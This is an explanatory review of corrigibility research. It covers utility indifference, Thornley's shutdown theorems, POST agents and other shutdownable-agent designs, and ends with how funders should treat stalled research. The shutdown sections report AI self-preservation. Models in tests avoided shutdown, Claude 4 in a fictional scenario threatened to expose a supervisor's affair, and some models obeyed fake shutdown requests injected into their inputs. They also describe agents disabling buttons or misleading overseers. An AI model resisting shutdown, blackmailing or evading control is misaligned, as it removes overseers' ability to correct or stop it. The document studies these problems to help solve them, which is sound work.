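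A researcher who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that the new plan answers most of Matolcsi's questions. ARC no longer accepts facts about a network's own calculations as brute facts. For example, it should be possible to work out from those calculations how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. Only facts about the outside world, such as which name follows "Barack", may go unexplained. The researcher acknowledged that separating the two kinds of fact still takes real work, which ARC has postponed until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

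The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) methods beat sampling on very wide networks with random weights, but according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, they still break down as the number of layers grows. The 2026 contest offers at least $100,000 for better methods, starting with random networks of eight hidden layers. Even tiny trained networks are difficult, and a method that worked on them would still be a long way from working on a language model.

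Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its programme as two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

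He also thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Such a failure would be stronger evidence that this approach doesn't work than that ELK is intractable, especially since the Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* page estimates that only 1 to 10 full-time staff work on the programme.

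## Do the failures of utility indifference show that shutdownable agents cannot be built?

Research on shutdownable agents is mostly mathematical, so people can often say exactly why a design fails. The problem arises because an agent with almost any goal will achieve less of it if it is shut down. A simple program is easy to stop, but a more capable agent might disable the shutdown code, block the button, talk people out of pressing it, or build a successor that has no button.

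### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form. Their agent has one utility function for its normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down safely, U_S. They looked for a way to combine the two so that the agent:

1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. has no incentive to prevent a press;
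3. has no incentive to cause a press;
4. builds other agents, including successors, only if they obey the button too; and
5. otherwise pursues U_N.

The most obvious design gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 units and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. By giving up 1 of those units, the agent can lower the chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows the expected value of each choice.

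| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent tries to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent tries to get the button pressed, and an agent that can't reach the button might do something harmful so that people press it. A reward of 10 works only while normal work is also worth 10. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent wins a lottery, which makes continuing to work worth more than the reward and gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

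### How utility indifference works

The reward therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. A very intelligent AI could take control of the detonator, so he suggested making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

In Soares and colleagues' version, an agent that takes action a receives U_N if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it receives U_S plus a compensating payoff:

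f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The first term pays the agent for the work it loses. The second cancels whatever it expects to get from shutting down. If p is the chance of a press after action a, the agent's expected utility is

(1 − p) · E[U_N | not pressed, a] + p · (E[U_S | pressed, a] + f(a))

Inserting f(a) cancels both U_S terms, which leaves

(1 − p) · E[U_N | not pressed, a] + p · E[U_N | not pressed, a] = E[U_N | not pressed, a]

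The chance of a press no longer appears in the formula, so the agent won't give up any of its work to change that chance. It also still shuts down when told to, because by then its first action has fixed f(a) and it can only increase its utility by increasing U_S.

But U_S has disappeared too. Until someone presses the button, the agent acts as if nobody ever will.

### What goes wrong

Suppose the agent is managing a building site and has to write software for the cranes. It can write software that ignores the shutdown button, which makes the project worth 11 if nobody presses it and −1,000 if somebody does, because the cranes keep moving. Or it can write software that brings the cranes to a safe stop, which makes the project worth 10 if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does.

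If the chance of a press is 50%, the reckless software is worth −494.5 on average and the safe software is worth 7. But utility indifference adds 1,011 to the reckless software's payoff after a press and only 6 to the safe software's. The reckless software is then worth 11 and the safe software 10, with or without a press, so the agent writes the reckless software even if a press is almost certain. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the gain in normal work or how large the damage after a press.

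The agent also has no reason to give its successors a working button or to repair its own. Carey and Everitt similarly argue in *Human Control* (2023) that an indifferent agent need not preserve its shutdown equipment or make sure that it receives the right instructions. This defeats much of the purpose of the research, because one of the aims listed in Arbital's *Utility indifference* is that the AI should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself.

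Utility indifference can also make an agent act as if being shut down after bad luck prevented the bad luck. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm. For the same reason, it would remove a device that presses the button after heads. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck so that people would press the button.

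Soares and colleagues thought the problem with luck might be fixable if the agent considered only what its actions cause, and not what an unpressed button would reveal about the coin. They thought the crane problem was harder because it comes from the compensation itself. Armstrong's version avoids the crane problem, but his agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

They also noticed a tension between the fourth and fifth requirements. If safe software for the cranes reduces normal work by 1 unit, an agent that pursues exactly U_N until someone presses the button can't choose that software. No design can meet both requirements when they are read this strictly. The formulation is therefore partly at fault, since any builder would give up 1 unit to avoid losing 1,000.

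### Three theorems about useful agents

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems that also apply to designs nobody has proposed yet. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Roughly, he proved that:

1. an agent that prefers what would happen without a press tries to prevent one, and an agent that prefers what would happen after a press tries to cause one;
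2. an agent with enough preferences to be useful will usually prefer one or the other; and
3. a patient agent is sometimes willing to pay to get its way, and a more patient one will pay more.

An agent that discovers facts illustrates the reasoning behind the second theorem. It can run for a short or a long time and find between 0 and 5 facts, and between runs of the same length it prefers the one with more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, it must prefer a long run with 5 facts to that short run, and that short run to a long run with 3. So for each short run, there is at most one long run that the agent finds equally good. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run, the agent can be indifferent in at most 6. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, which can give it a reason to tamper with the button.

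The third theorem shows that an agent can be willing to give up something it values to prevent its shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and considers shutting down tomorrow morning exactly as good as working tomorrow and finding nothing. Then it will give up today's 50 facts if that lets it prevent tomorrow's shutdown and find 101 facts.

The theorems depend on these conditions:

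| Condition | What it means | Theorems that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | The preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | An agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward induction | The agent thinks at least one step ahead | 1 |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | If everything else is the same, the agent doesn't care whether it tampered with the button | 1 |
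| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to the agent | 1 |
| Better chances | The agent prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers | 1 |
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or considers them exactly equal | 2, 3 |
| Pareto indifference | The agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when someone presses the button | 3 |
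| Patience | The agent will sometimes accept less now for more later | 3 |

Together, the theorems give designers a list of conditions that a shutdownable agent might violate. Utility indifference violates option set independence, because the compensation depends on what the agent could otherwise have got. Thornley briefly considered the other conditions and found none that a useful agent could clearly violate to become shutdownable, but he did not prove that none exists.

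Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved another theorem, about trained agents in situations unlike any in training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, and show that in some of these new situations most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) finds the assumption implausible. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, although there were no albino snakes in its training. The theorem is correct, but this objection greatly weakens it as evidence about real systems.

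### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Many people couldn't say whether they would rather be a teacher or a carpenter, and an extra £1 a year for teaching wouldn't settle it. If they considered the two jobs exactly equally good, the extra pound would make them prefer teaching. Instead, they have a *preferential gap* between the jobs, which the completeness condition rules out.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving AI agents such gaps. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens in one run. The agent that discovers facts would still prefer 5 facts to 4 in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent maximize expected utility while ignoring how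 likely each length is.

This resembles utility indifference, but the agent still cares what happens in a run that ends early. Suppose it gives equal weight to runs with and without a button press. It then values the reckless crane software at −494.5 and the safe software at 7, whatever the real chance of a press, so it chooses the safe software.

The problem with luck shrinks but doesn't disappear. If people press the button 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, building the arm raises the value of the coin toss for this agent from 5 to about 5.5, compared with 10 under utility indifference. The agent might also build successors that don't obey the button. Defenders of POST answer that people would probably notice, because the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing.

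Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) also trained simple agents to behave this way in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. The agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay their shutdown. The reward shrinks if an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the best strategy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as possible, and the agents learned to do both.

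Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their post of the same name reports a test in which the language models could pay to influence when they were shut down, a situation they had not encountered in training.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
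| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training had a clear effect in an unfamiliar situation, but a model that still gives something up to influence its shutdown 30% of the time isn't safe to rely on. Nobody knows whether more training would lower that rate, or whether the effect would last in agents that can do much more than choose an answer.

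Thorstad's main objection is that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100. An ordinary agent would press the button to get 100, while a POST agent that picks each length half the time would average 50.5. The team's measure of usefulness doesn't count this as a loss because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. On that measure, the trained grid agents scored 11% and 18% higher than ordinary agents.

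Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. A defender of POST can also reply that people, not the agent, should decide how long it runs, and that people can leave it on. This reply works for an office assistant, but less well for a robot on a remote site that has to recharge its own battery.

### Agents that think people may know better

Another idea is to make the agent uncertain about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this in 2017 as the *off-switch game*, in which the agent can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide.

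Suppose the agent assigns a 70% chance to its plan being worth 10 to people and a 30% chance to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 1. Waiting for someone who knows whether the plan is good, and will stop it if it is bad, has an expected value of 7. The agent therefore has an incentive to leave that person a working off switch.

Thornley's conditions can all hold in the off-switch game, but his theorem assumes that tampering with the button changes only the chance of a press. In this game, tampering also changes what the agent can expect if nobody presses. An agent that leaves the switch alone can infer that its plan is probably good if the person lets it continue, but an agent that has blocked the switch learns nothing from the lack of a press.

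The incentive to wait gets weaker as the agent becomes more confident. In the example, waiting is worthwhile if the person would make the wrong decision less than 46% of the time. If the agent is 99% sure that its plan is good, it will wait only if the person is wrong less than 2% of the time. Sven Neth pointed out in 2025 that an agent might also place no value on learning more, or might not expect to learn what people want.

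A mistake in how the agent learns about people's wishes would be even worse. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is told to maximize people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what produces it. The agent would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. Because it was always certain of its goal, it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Thorstad thinks a less exact version of the idea is enough to prevent catastrophes. An urgent request to shut down is good evidence that continuing would be disastrous, so an agent that cares even moderately about people has a reason to comply. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. He argues that Thornley's theorems describe what an agent wants before anyone asks it to stop.

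Thorstad's objection is fair when the theorems are used as proof that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. But it assumes that the agent has learned to care about people to some extent, and developers want a shutdown button partly because the agent might have learned the wrong goal.

### Agents that want to be shut down or corrected

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown the agent's final goal. If the agent learned to escape human control, it would use that ability to shut itself down, which would harm nobody and warn its developers. This agent can meet all of Thornley's conditions. It always tries to cause a button press, so the proposal works by dropping the third requirement.

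Soares and colleagues object that an agent that wants to be shut down might threaten or harm people to make them do it. Goldstein and Robinson consider this less serious than it looks, because an agent that can reach its own off-button will just press it. This reply is weaker for an agent that can reach people but not the button. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) raises a different objection, that such an agent will switch itself off instead of working. Developers could keep the button out of its reach until it finishes a task, but then it might again pressure people to shut it down.

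In 2024, Max Harms proposed training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. The agent would aim to keep people able to correct it, and would do other work only because they asked it to. It would not be indifferent to attempts to manipulate the button, because avoiding tampering would be part of its goal.

Thornley had already argued that developers couldn't be confident in such an aversion. An agent trained not to block the button might build a decoy button, mislead the people in charge or get another agent to do the blocking. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually attractive opportunity. Harms answers that an agent with no other goal has nothing to gain by tampering, and that one whose training went slightly wrong would probably help people fix the error. That is plausible for small errors, but nobody has defined corrigibility precisely enough to tell how large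 an error would still be safe.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi gives the agent several goals and ranks them: obeying people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting its impact and, last, doing its task. This design also gives up indifference to button manipulation.

Soares and colleagues foresaw that a strict ranking could lead an agent to spend all its time checking that it can still shut down, because preserving that ability comes before everything else. Nayebi limits this by using large but finite weights. If obedience has a weight of 1,000 and the whole task is worth 1, the agent abandons the task only for checks that raise the chance of obeying by more than 0.1 percentage points. He also proves that small errors in learning the goals lead to only a small chance of violating them. But developers still have to train an agent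 to have roughly the right goals.

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is closer to utility indifference. It changes how an agent with an existing goal scores its actions. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent any change to its goal without penalty. It receives that predicted reward even if it accepts the change, so it gains nothing by resisting. Hudson tested the method in small simulations and by describing it to a model in a prompt.

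Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do serious damage before anyone asks it to change, and that it may accidentally prevent a shutdown while doing something else. Hudson suggests combining the transformation with incentives to act cautiously. That would help, but the transformation is then only one part of a safe design.

### How many different ideas have people tried?

These are seven proposals but only about five ideas.

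| Idea | Proposals | How it avoids the theorems' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Compensate the agent | Utility indifference; Hudson's transformation | Gives up option set independence |
| Remove its preference about how long it runs | POST | Gives up completeness |
| Make it uncertain about its goal | Off-switch game | Changes what the agent learns by leaving the button alone |
| Make it want shutdown | Goldstein and Robinson's proposal | Accepts that the agent will cause a press |
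| Make it value obedience | Harms's single target; Nayebi's ranking | Gives up indifference to button manipulation |

The effective number of approaches among these proposals is about 4.5, so they are much more varied than those from the contest on eliciting latent knowledge. But only utility indifference has clearly failed by the standard its designers set. The other proposals face objections that nobody has fully answered, and most have had little or no testing.

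All seven designs also assume that developers can give an agent the preferences the design requires, and that the agent will keep them as it becomes more capable. If either part of this assumption is false, all seven fail, however good the mathematics is. The work on POST directly tests whether developers can give an agent the required preferences, so even its modest results are valuable.

### Do today's models accept shutdown?

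Results from tests of existing models are mixed. Thorstad summarizes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who warned thirteen models that continuing a series of maths problems would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. When told to allow it, GPT-5 never avoided it and o3 did so in 2% of cases, but Grok 4 still did in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced the figure to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that all three models they tested stopped resisting when told they could comply by requesting the next problem as usual.

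In another experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails that revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Newer models usually stop when asked, but none does so every time. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into records of coding work and tested seven models 63,000 times. The models could check whether a request came from an authorized person. They failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of work. The table shows the results for the type of work with the most failures and for two tests in which the models could not check authorization.

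| Model | Failed to stop, with a way to check | Failed to stop, without one | Stopped for a fake request hidden in a file or search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
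| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Models that obeyed genuine requests tended to obey fake ones as well when they had no way to check which were genuine. The five requirements don't cover this problem because they assume that only the right people can press the button.

In recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The models often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished, but these explanations may not reflect the real cause. One model received a warning that its budget was running out, with an instruction to stop at once, and treated it as a reason to work faster.

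These results are only weak evidence about whether shutdownable agents are possible. A 2% failure rate would be alarming in a system that could cause a disaster, but clearer instructions removed most of the resistance, which suggests that much of it came from confusion about what people wanted. The models in Biyani and colleagues' tests also had no real opportunity to build successors or take control of a switch, while the theorems are about agents that have such opportunities.

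### What has failed

Utility indifference, in the form that Soares and colleagues analysed, has failed as a complete design. A better implementation wouldn't help, because the compensation that makes the agent ignore the chance that the button will be pressed also makes it ignore what happens afterwards. The strict version of the five requirements also fails whenever the agent has to give up any of its normal work to keep the button effective.

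Thornley's theorems count against a much larger class of agents, namely patient, useful ones that can compare any two outcomes and care only about results. Many people would think of a competent AI agent this way, so the theorems are a serious warning. But they don't cover agents that have preferential gaps or that dislike tampering for its own sake, and researchers have begun to train agents with something like these gaps.

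Nobody has shown that building shutdownable agents is an intractable problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's failure to find a formula for corrigibility mainly concerns agents that maximize a utility function, and Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might require abandoning that framework.

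## When should work on a stalled problem stop, spread out or change its question?

When research has neither solved a problem nor shown it to be intractable, funders still have to decide what to do with next year's money. They have at least six options and can combine several of them.

| Option | Evidence that favours it | Cost if the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with the same approach | Results keep improving, or poor execution explains the failures | Years of work on a method that cannot succeed |
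| Stop | The known reason for failure covers every feasible approach, or success is too unlikely to justify the expense | People go without a solution they could have had |
| Spread effort over other approaches | Most attempts shared an assumption that nobody has tested | Many half-finished attempts, none thorough enough to show much |
| Change the formulation | The obstacle depends on a condition that people can do without | A solution to an easier problem that leaves the original danger in place |
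| Try to prove impossibility | The same obstacle defeats very different proposals | Years spent on a theorem that nobody can prove, or that people later apply too widely |
| Wait for better tools | Attempts fail at a step that new mathematics, faster computers or more capable AI would make much easier | The solution arrives after the systems that needed it |

Trying to prove that a problem can't be solved can help even people who hope for a solution. Thornley's theorems about shutdown, for example, gave designers a list of conditions that a shutdownable agent might violate. Looking for a negative answer as well also keeps a field from pursuing only a positive one. Mathematicians pursued only a proof of the unit distance conjecture, which was false.

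### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organization 80,000 Hours have compared problems by three factors:

- *Importance* is the good done by solving a given share of the problem.
- *Tractability* is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- *Neglectedness* is the percentage by which one more dollar increases the resources.

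Multiplying them gives the good done per extra dollar:

(good / share solved) × (share solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / dollar)

Cotton-Barratt derived a similar product from his model of problems of unknown difficulty. If a solution would be worth B a year, the world spends R a year on the problem, and p is the probability of success by the time total spending rises from its current level z to y, then each extra dollar is worth roughly pB / (R · ln(y/z)).

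He tried this on nuclear fusion, a famously slow field. He guessed that a solution would be worth $1 trillion a year, that the world spends $5 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold. On those guesses, each extra dollar yields about $22 of benefit. With only a 10% chance, it would still yield over $4. These numbers are very rough, but they show that a low chance of success isn't enough to justify stopping.

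### How a crowded approach can condemn a neglected one

Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate, and people often judge it by how past work has gone. That can be badly misleading if most of that work used one approach.

In the log-uniform model, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is ln(z/x) / ln(y/x), where x and y are the lowest and highest plausible difficulty. The chance that one more unit of effort brings the solution is the slope of this formula, 1 / (z · ln(y/x)). But we already know that the first z units failed, which had probability ln(y/z) / ln(y/x). Dividing the slope by that probability gives the chance of success from the next unit:

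1 / (z · ln(y/z))

This assumes that a solution exists. Otherwise, we multiply it by the current probability that one does.

Suppose researchers have spent 1,000 researcher-years on one approach to a problem and 10 on another. Suppose also that either approach could work and would take at most 100,000 researcher-years.

| | Crowded approach | Neglected approach |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years so far | 1,000 | 10 |
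| Chance that the next researcher-year succeeds | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| Chance that the next 10 succeed | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Chance that doubling the effort succeeds | 15% | 7.5% |

One more researcher-year does 50 times as much good on the neglected approach as on the crowded one. The crowded approach is more tractable by the usual definition, because doubling its effort is twice as likely to succeed, but that doubling takes 1,000 researcher-years, compared with 10 for the neglected approach.

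A reviewer who combines the effort spent on both approaches would set z at 1,010 and give any new project a 0.02% chance, which is 50 times too low for the neglected approach. Instead, z should count only *effective* effort, meaning work that could have led to success by the approach in question. If the neglected approach depends on the same false assumption as the crowded one, it isn't really new, and its small z doesn't make it more promising.

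People often have good reasons for neglecting an approach, so a neglected approach may well be less likely to work at all. Suppose the crowded approach has a 50% chance of being workable and the neglected one only 5%. The neglected one is still the better use of the next researcher-year until it has received about 40 more researcher-years. However, the formula fails for an approach that needs a lot of work before it can succeed. If nobody could succeed with fewer than 500 researcher-years, the next 10 would achieve nothing by themselves.

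### Does tractability vary by more than a factor of 100?

If most solvable problems are about equally tractable, funders can concentrate on importance and neglectedness. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) argues for something close to this. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if resources double, and it assumes that each further doubling achieves about as much.

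A problem ten times less tractable than the baseline would need about ten doublings of resources, or 1,000 times as much, for the same 10% chance of being solved. According to the essay, most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that, even starting a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by the next doubling, and such opportunities are rare. Most problems should therefore lie between these two extremes, which differ in tractability by a factor of 100.

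Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect each doubling of effort to achieve about as much as the last in a field with many separate problems. Suppose as many problems take 10 to 100 units of effort as take 100 to 1,000, and the harder ones are no more valuable. If researchers solve the easiest first, each tenfold increase in effort yields roughly the same benefit. He warns that this pattern may not hold near the beginning or end of a field.

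The essay allows exceptions for problems that are unsolvable in theory, that nobody knows how to attack, or that have a very different pattern of returns. Readers added others. One pointed out that assuming equal returns to each doubling is a default for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. In early 2020, it was clear that raising spending on a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would not get it to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might.

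Another reader objected that past failure is also evidence about the chance of future success. A school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem and tried every method they know could reasonably put the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours below 1%. One reply was that a research field is less likely than a student to run out of things to try. A third reader had looked for ways to fund adaptation to extreme heat, found no organization to give money to, and suspected that extreme neglect is often a sign that a problem is hard to make progress on.

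People disagree about whether stalled problems are exceptions to the argument. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to attack the core of alignment can accept the whole argument and still consider alignment thousands of times less tractable than other problems. But by the same argument, a critic who accepts that a problem is solvable and that someone has a plausible approach needs a specific reason to call it hopeless.

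### When to wait

Cotton-Barratt also compares spending a dollar on research now with saving it for a year. Spending it now adds a chance k/z of having the solution a year earlier, where k is p / ln(y/z). A saved dollar earns interest at rate i. Spending now is better if kB/z is greater than i, so total spending should rise until it reaches kB/i.

If a solution is worth $1 billion a year, k is 1/15 and i is 3%, spending should continue until the total reaches about $2.2 billion. But i should also include any expected fall in the cost of research. If AI agents will halve that cost within a year, a dollar saved until then will buy more than twice as much research, which raises i to about 106%. The spending limit drops to about $63 million, and a field that has already spent more than that should wait.

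This reasoning assumes that delaying a solution loses only the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. A safety method may lose nearly all its value if dangerous systems arrive first, and the AI agents that make safety research easier may also bring those systems sooner. Waiting makes most sense for the parts of a problem that new tools will clearly make easier, if there will still be time to use the results.

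### Returning to abandoned approaches

People who decide to spread their effort also need to know when to leave each approach. Wu shows that if they know how hard the problem is, they should give each new approach the same amount of effort, then drop it for good. If they don't know, the best plan is to alternate between new approaches and old ones.

In one of Wu's examples, three quarters of approaches are valid, and a valid one works twice as fast on an easy problem as on a hard one. The solver spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach. By then, a valid approach would have succeeded 88% of the time on an easy problem and 65% on a hard one. The solver gives a second approach the same amount of time, then divides effort between the two until time 2.25. Finding a third approach isn't worth the effort until then.

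Returning to the first approach makes sense because the second failure makes that approach more likely to be valid, as in the earlier example of ten approaches, and makes a new one look less promising. The solver should therefore give every approach more time as failures accumulate.

Whether to stop looking for new approaches depends on what "hard" means. If hard problems only take longer, Wu's solver never permanently stops looking for new approaches. If they are impossible, the solver should start only a limited number. It then keeps working on the old ones, but only because that work is free in the model. If it had to pay salaries, it should also stop altogether at some point.

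Wu then considers an investor who pays an entrepreneur a share of the value of success and cannot see which approaches the entrepreneur is pursuing. Both want success as soon as possible. But the entrepreneur bears the whole cost of developing a new idea and receives only part of the benefit, so the entrepreneur stays too long with each approach and tries too few.

Something similar could easily happen in research. A scientist who changes approach may spend a year learning new methods and publish nothing, while the benefits of a solution go mostly to other people. A research funder, unlike Wu's investor, can usually see roughly what people are working on, so it can pay for that year directly.

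If Wu's investor offers a larger share, the entrepreneur tries more approaches, but the investor keeps less of the value. A larger share for early success encourages the entrepreneur to start new approaches while there is still plenty of time to use them. But as failures make both more pessimistic, the investor may have to raise the share again to keep the search going. In some cases the best contract pays more for a later success than for an earlier one, so the entrepreneur loses little by failing early.

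### What funders have done

Two large funders of alignment research have published enough to show how they make these choices. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). It starred its favourite areas. One was alternatives to adversarial training, because that method had failed to make language model agents reliably avoid misaligned goals.

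In its detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy favoured methods that don't search for inputs that make a model misbehave, since a thorough search may become infeasible. Adversarial training depends on finding such inputs, so the foundation was offering money to people who reject one of adversarial training's main assumptions. It also suggested an easier version of the problem, preventing only harmful behaviour that requires competence, such as useful help with making a bomb, rather than every kind of error.

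Open Philanthropy was more cautious about entirely new ideas. It acknowledged that current approaches might all be inadequate for aligning superintelligent systems, and it invited new ones. But it said it would set a high bar for these proposals, and it advised applicants with several options to choose another area. It also admitted that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew. A high bar is understandable when proposals are hard to judge, but it discourages the work most likely to be independent of approaches that have already failed.

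The foundation's team also pitches neglected projects to researchers, and it assesses possible grants by importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by the research training programme MATS.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took a different approach, with a fund backed by governments, companies and philanthropists. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The institute chose areas that it thought the safety community "currently underrates", and organized its questions by academic discipline to attract people with different tools.

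UK AISI also funds attempts to prove that something can't be done. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* asks when methods for supervising AI are provably impossible. One question concerns the debate protocol in which Bob estimates probabilities. The proof that good enough estimates exist uses an exponential-time algorithm, and the institute thinks exponential time is probably unavoidable. It asks researchers to prove this or find a counterexample. The same funding also supports changing the question, by looking for natural assumptions under which a fast algorithm would work.

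These documents show what the funders asked for, but not whether the projects they chose were independent. The institute has closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Deciding before the results come in

A team that decides when to stop only after a failure can always find a reason to continue. It is better to write down beforehand what a valid approach should achieve by a certain date. Suppose a team thinks its approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and that a valid approach would have an 80% chance of passing a particular test within 18 months, while an invalid one would have no chance. If the approach fails the test, the chance that it is valid drops to 17%. A team that had agreed to move on if that chance fell below 20% would do so without arguing about whether 80% had been too optimistic.

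Grant conditions can include such tests. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* makes monthly payments depend on reports about milestones. A milestone helps with this decision only if a flawed approach would probably miss it. "Publish two papers" doesn't qualify, since researchers can publish papers on an approach that will never work.

A team that moves on should leave a record of how much effort it spent, where the approach failed, which assumptions it needed, and which new tool or result would justify trying again. Sorting these records by assumption lets a funder see when twenty failures relied on the same assumption and so count as one. It also helps people find abandoned approaches worth retrying. Journals rarely publish failures, so funders may have to require and pay for the records.

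Funders can also reserve part of their budget for proposals that reject the assumption behind most of the failures. In the earlier example of 50 failed attempts, an attempt that avoided the shared assumption was far more likely to succeed than another that relied on it. Otherwise, such proposals have to compete before reviewers who probably built their careers on that assumption. Applicants should still have to explain why the assumption might be false and how they would test their alternative cheaply, because rejecting a popular assumption doesn't make a proposal good.

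How sure a funder should be before it stops depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose another year of work costs $5 million and a solution would be worth $1 billion. The problem is either intractable or has a 2% chance of being solved that year. Continuing on an intractable problem wastes $5 million. Stopping when there was a 2% chance of success gives up $20 million of expected benefit to save $5 million, a net loss of $15 million. The funder should therefore continue unless it is at least 75% sure that the problem is intractable.

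That threshold would be lower if the funding led AI developers to count on a solution and build systems that need one, because continuing would then risk much more than the money. But a mistaken decision to stop is harder to notice, since nobody sees the solution the cancelled work would have found, so a funder that stops should also write down what would make it start again.
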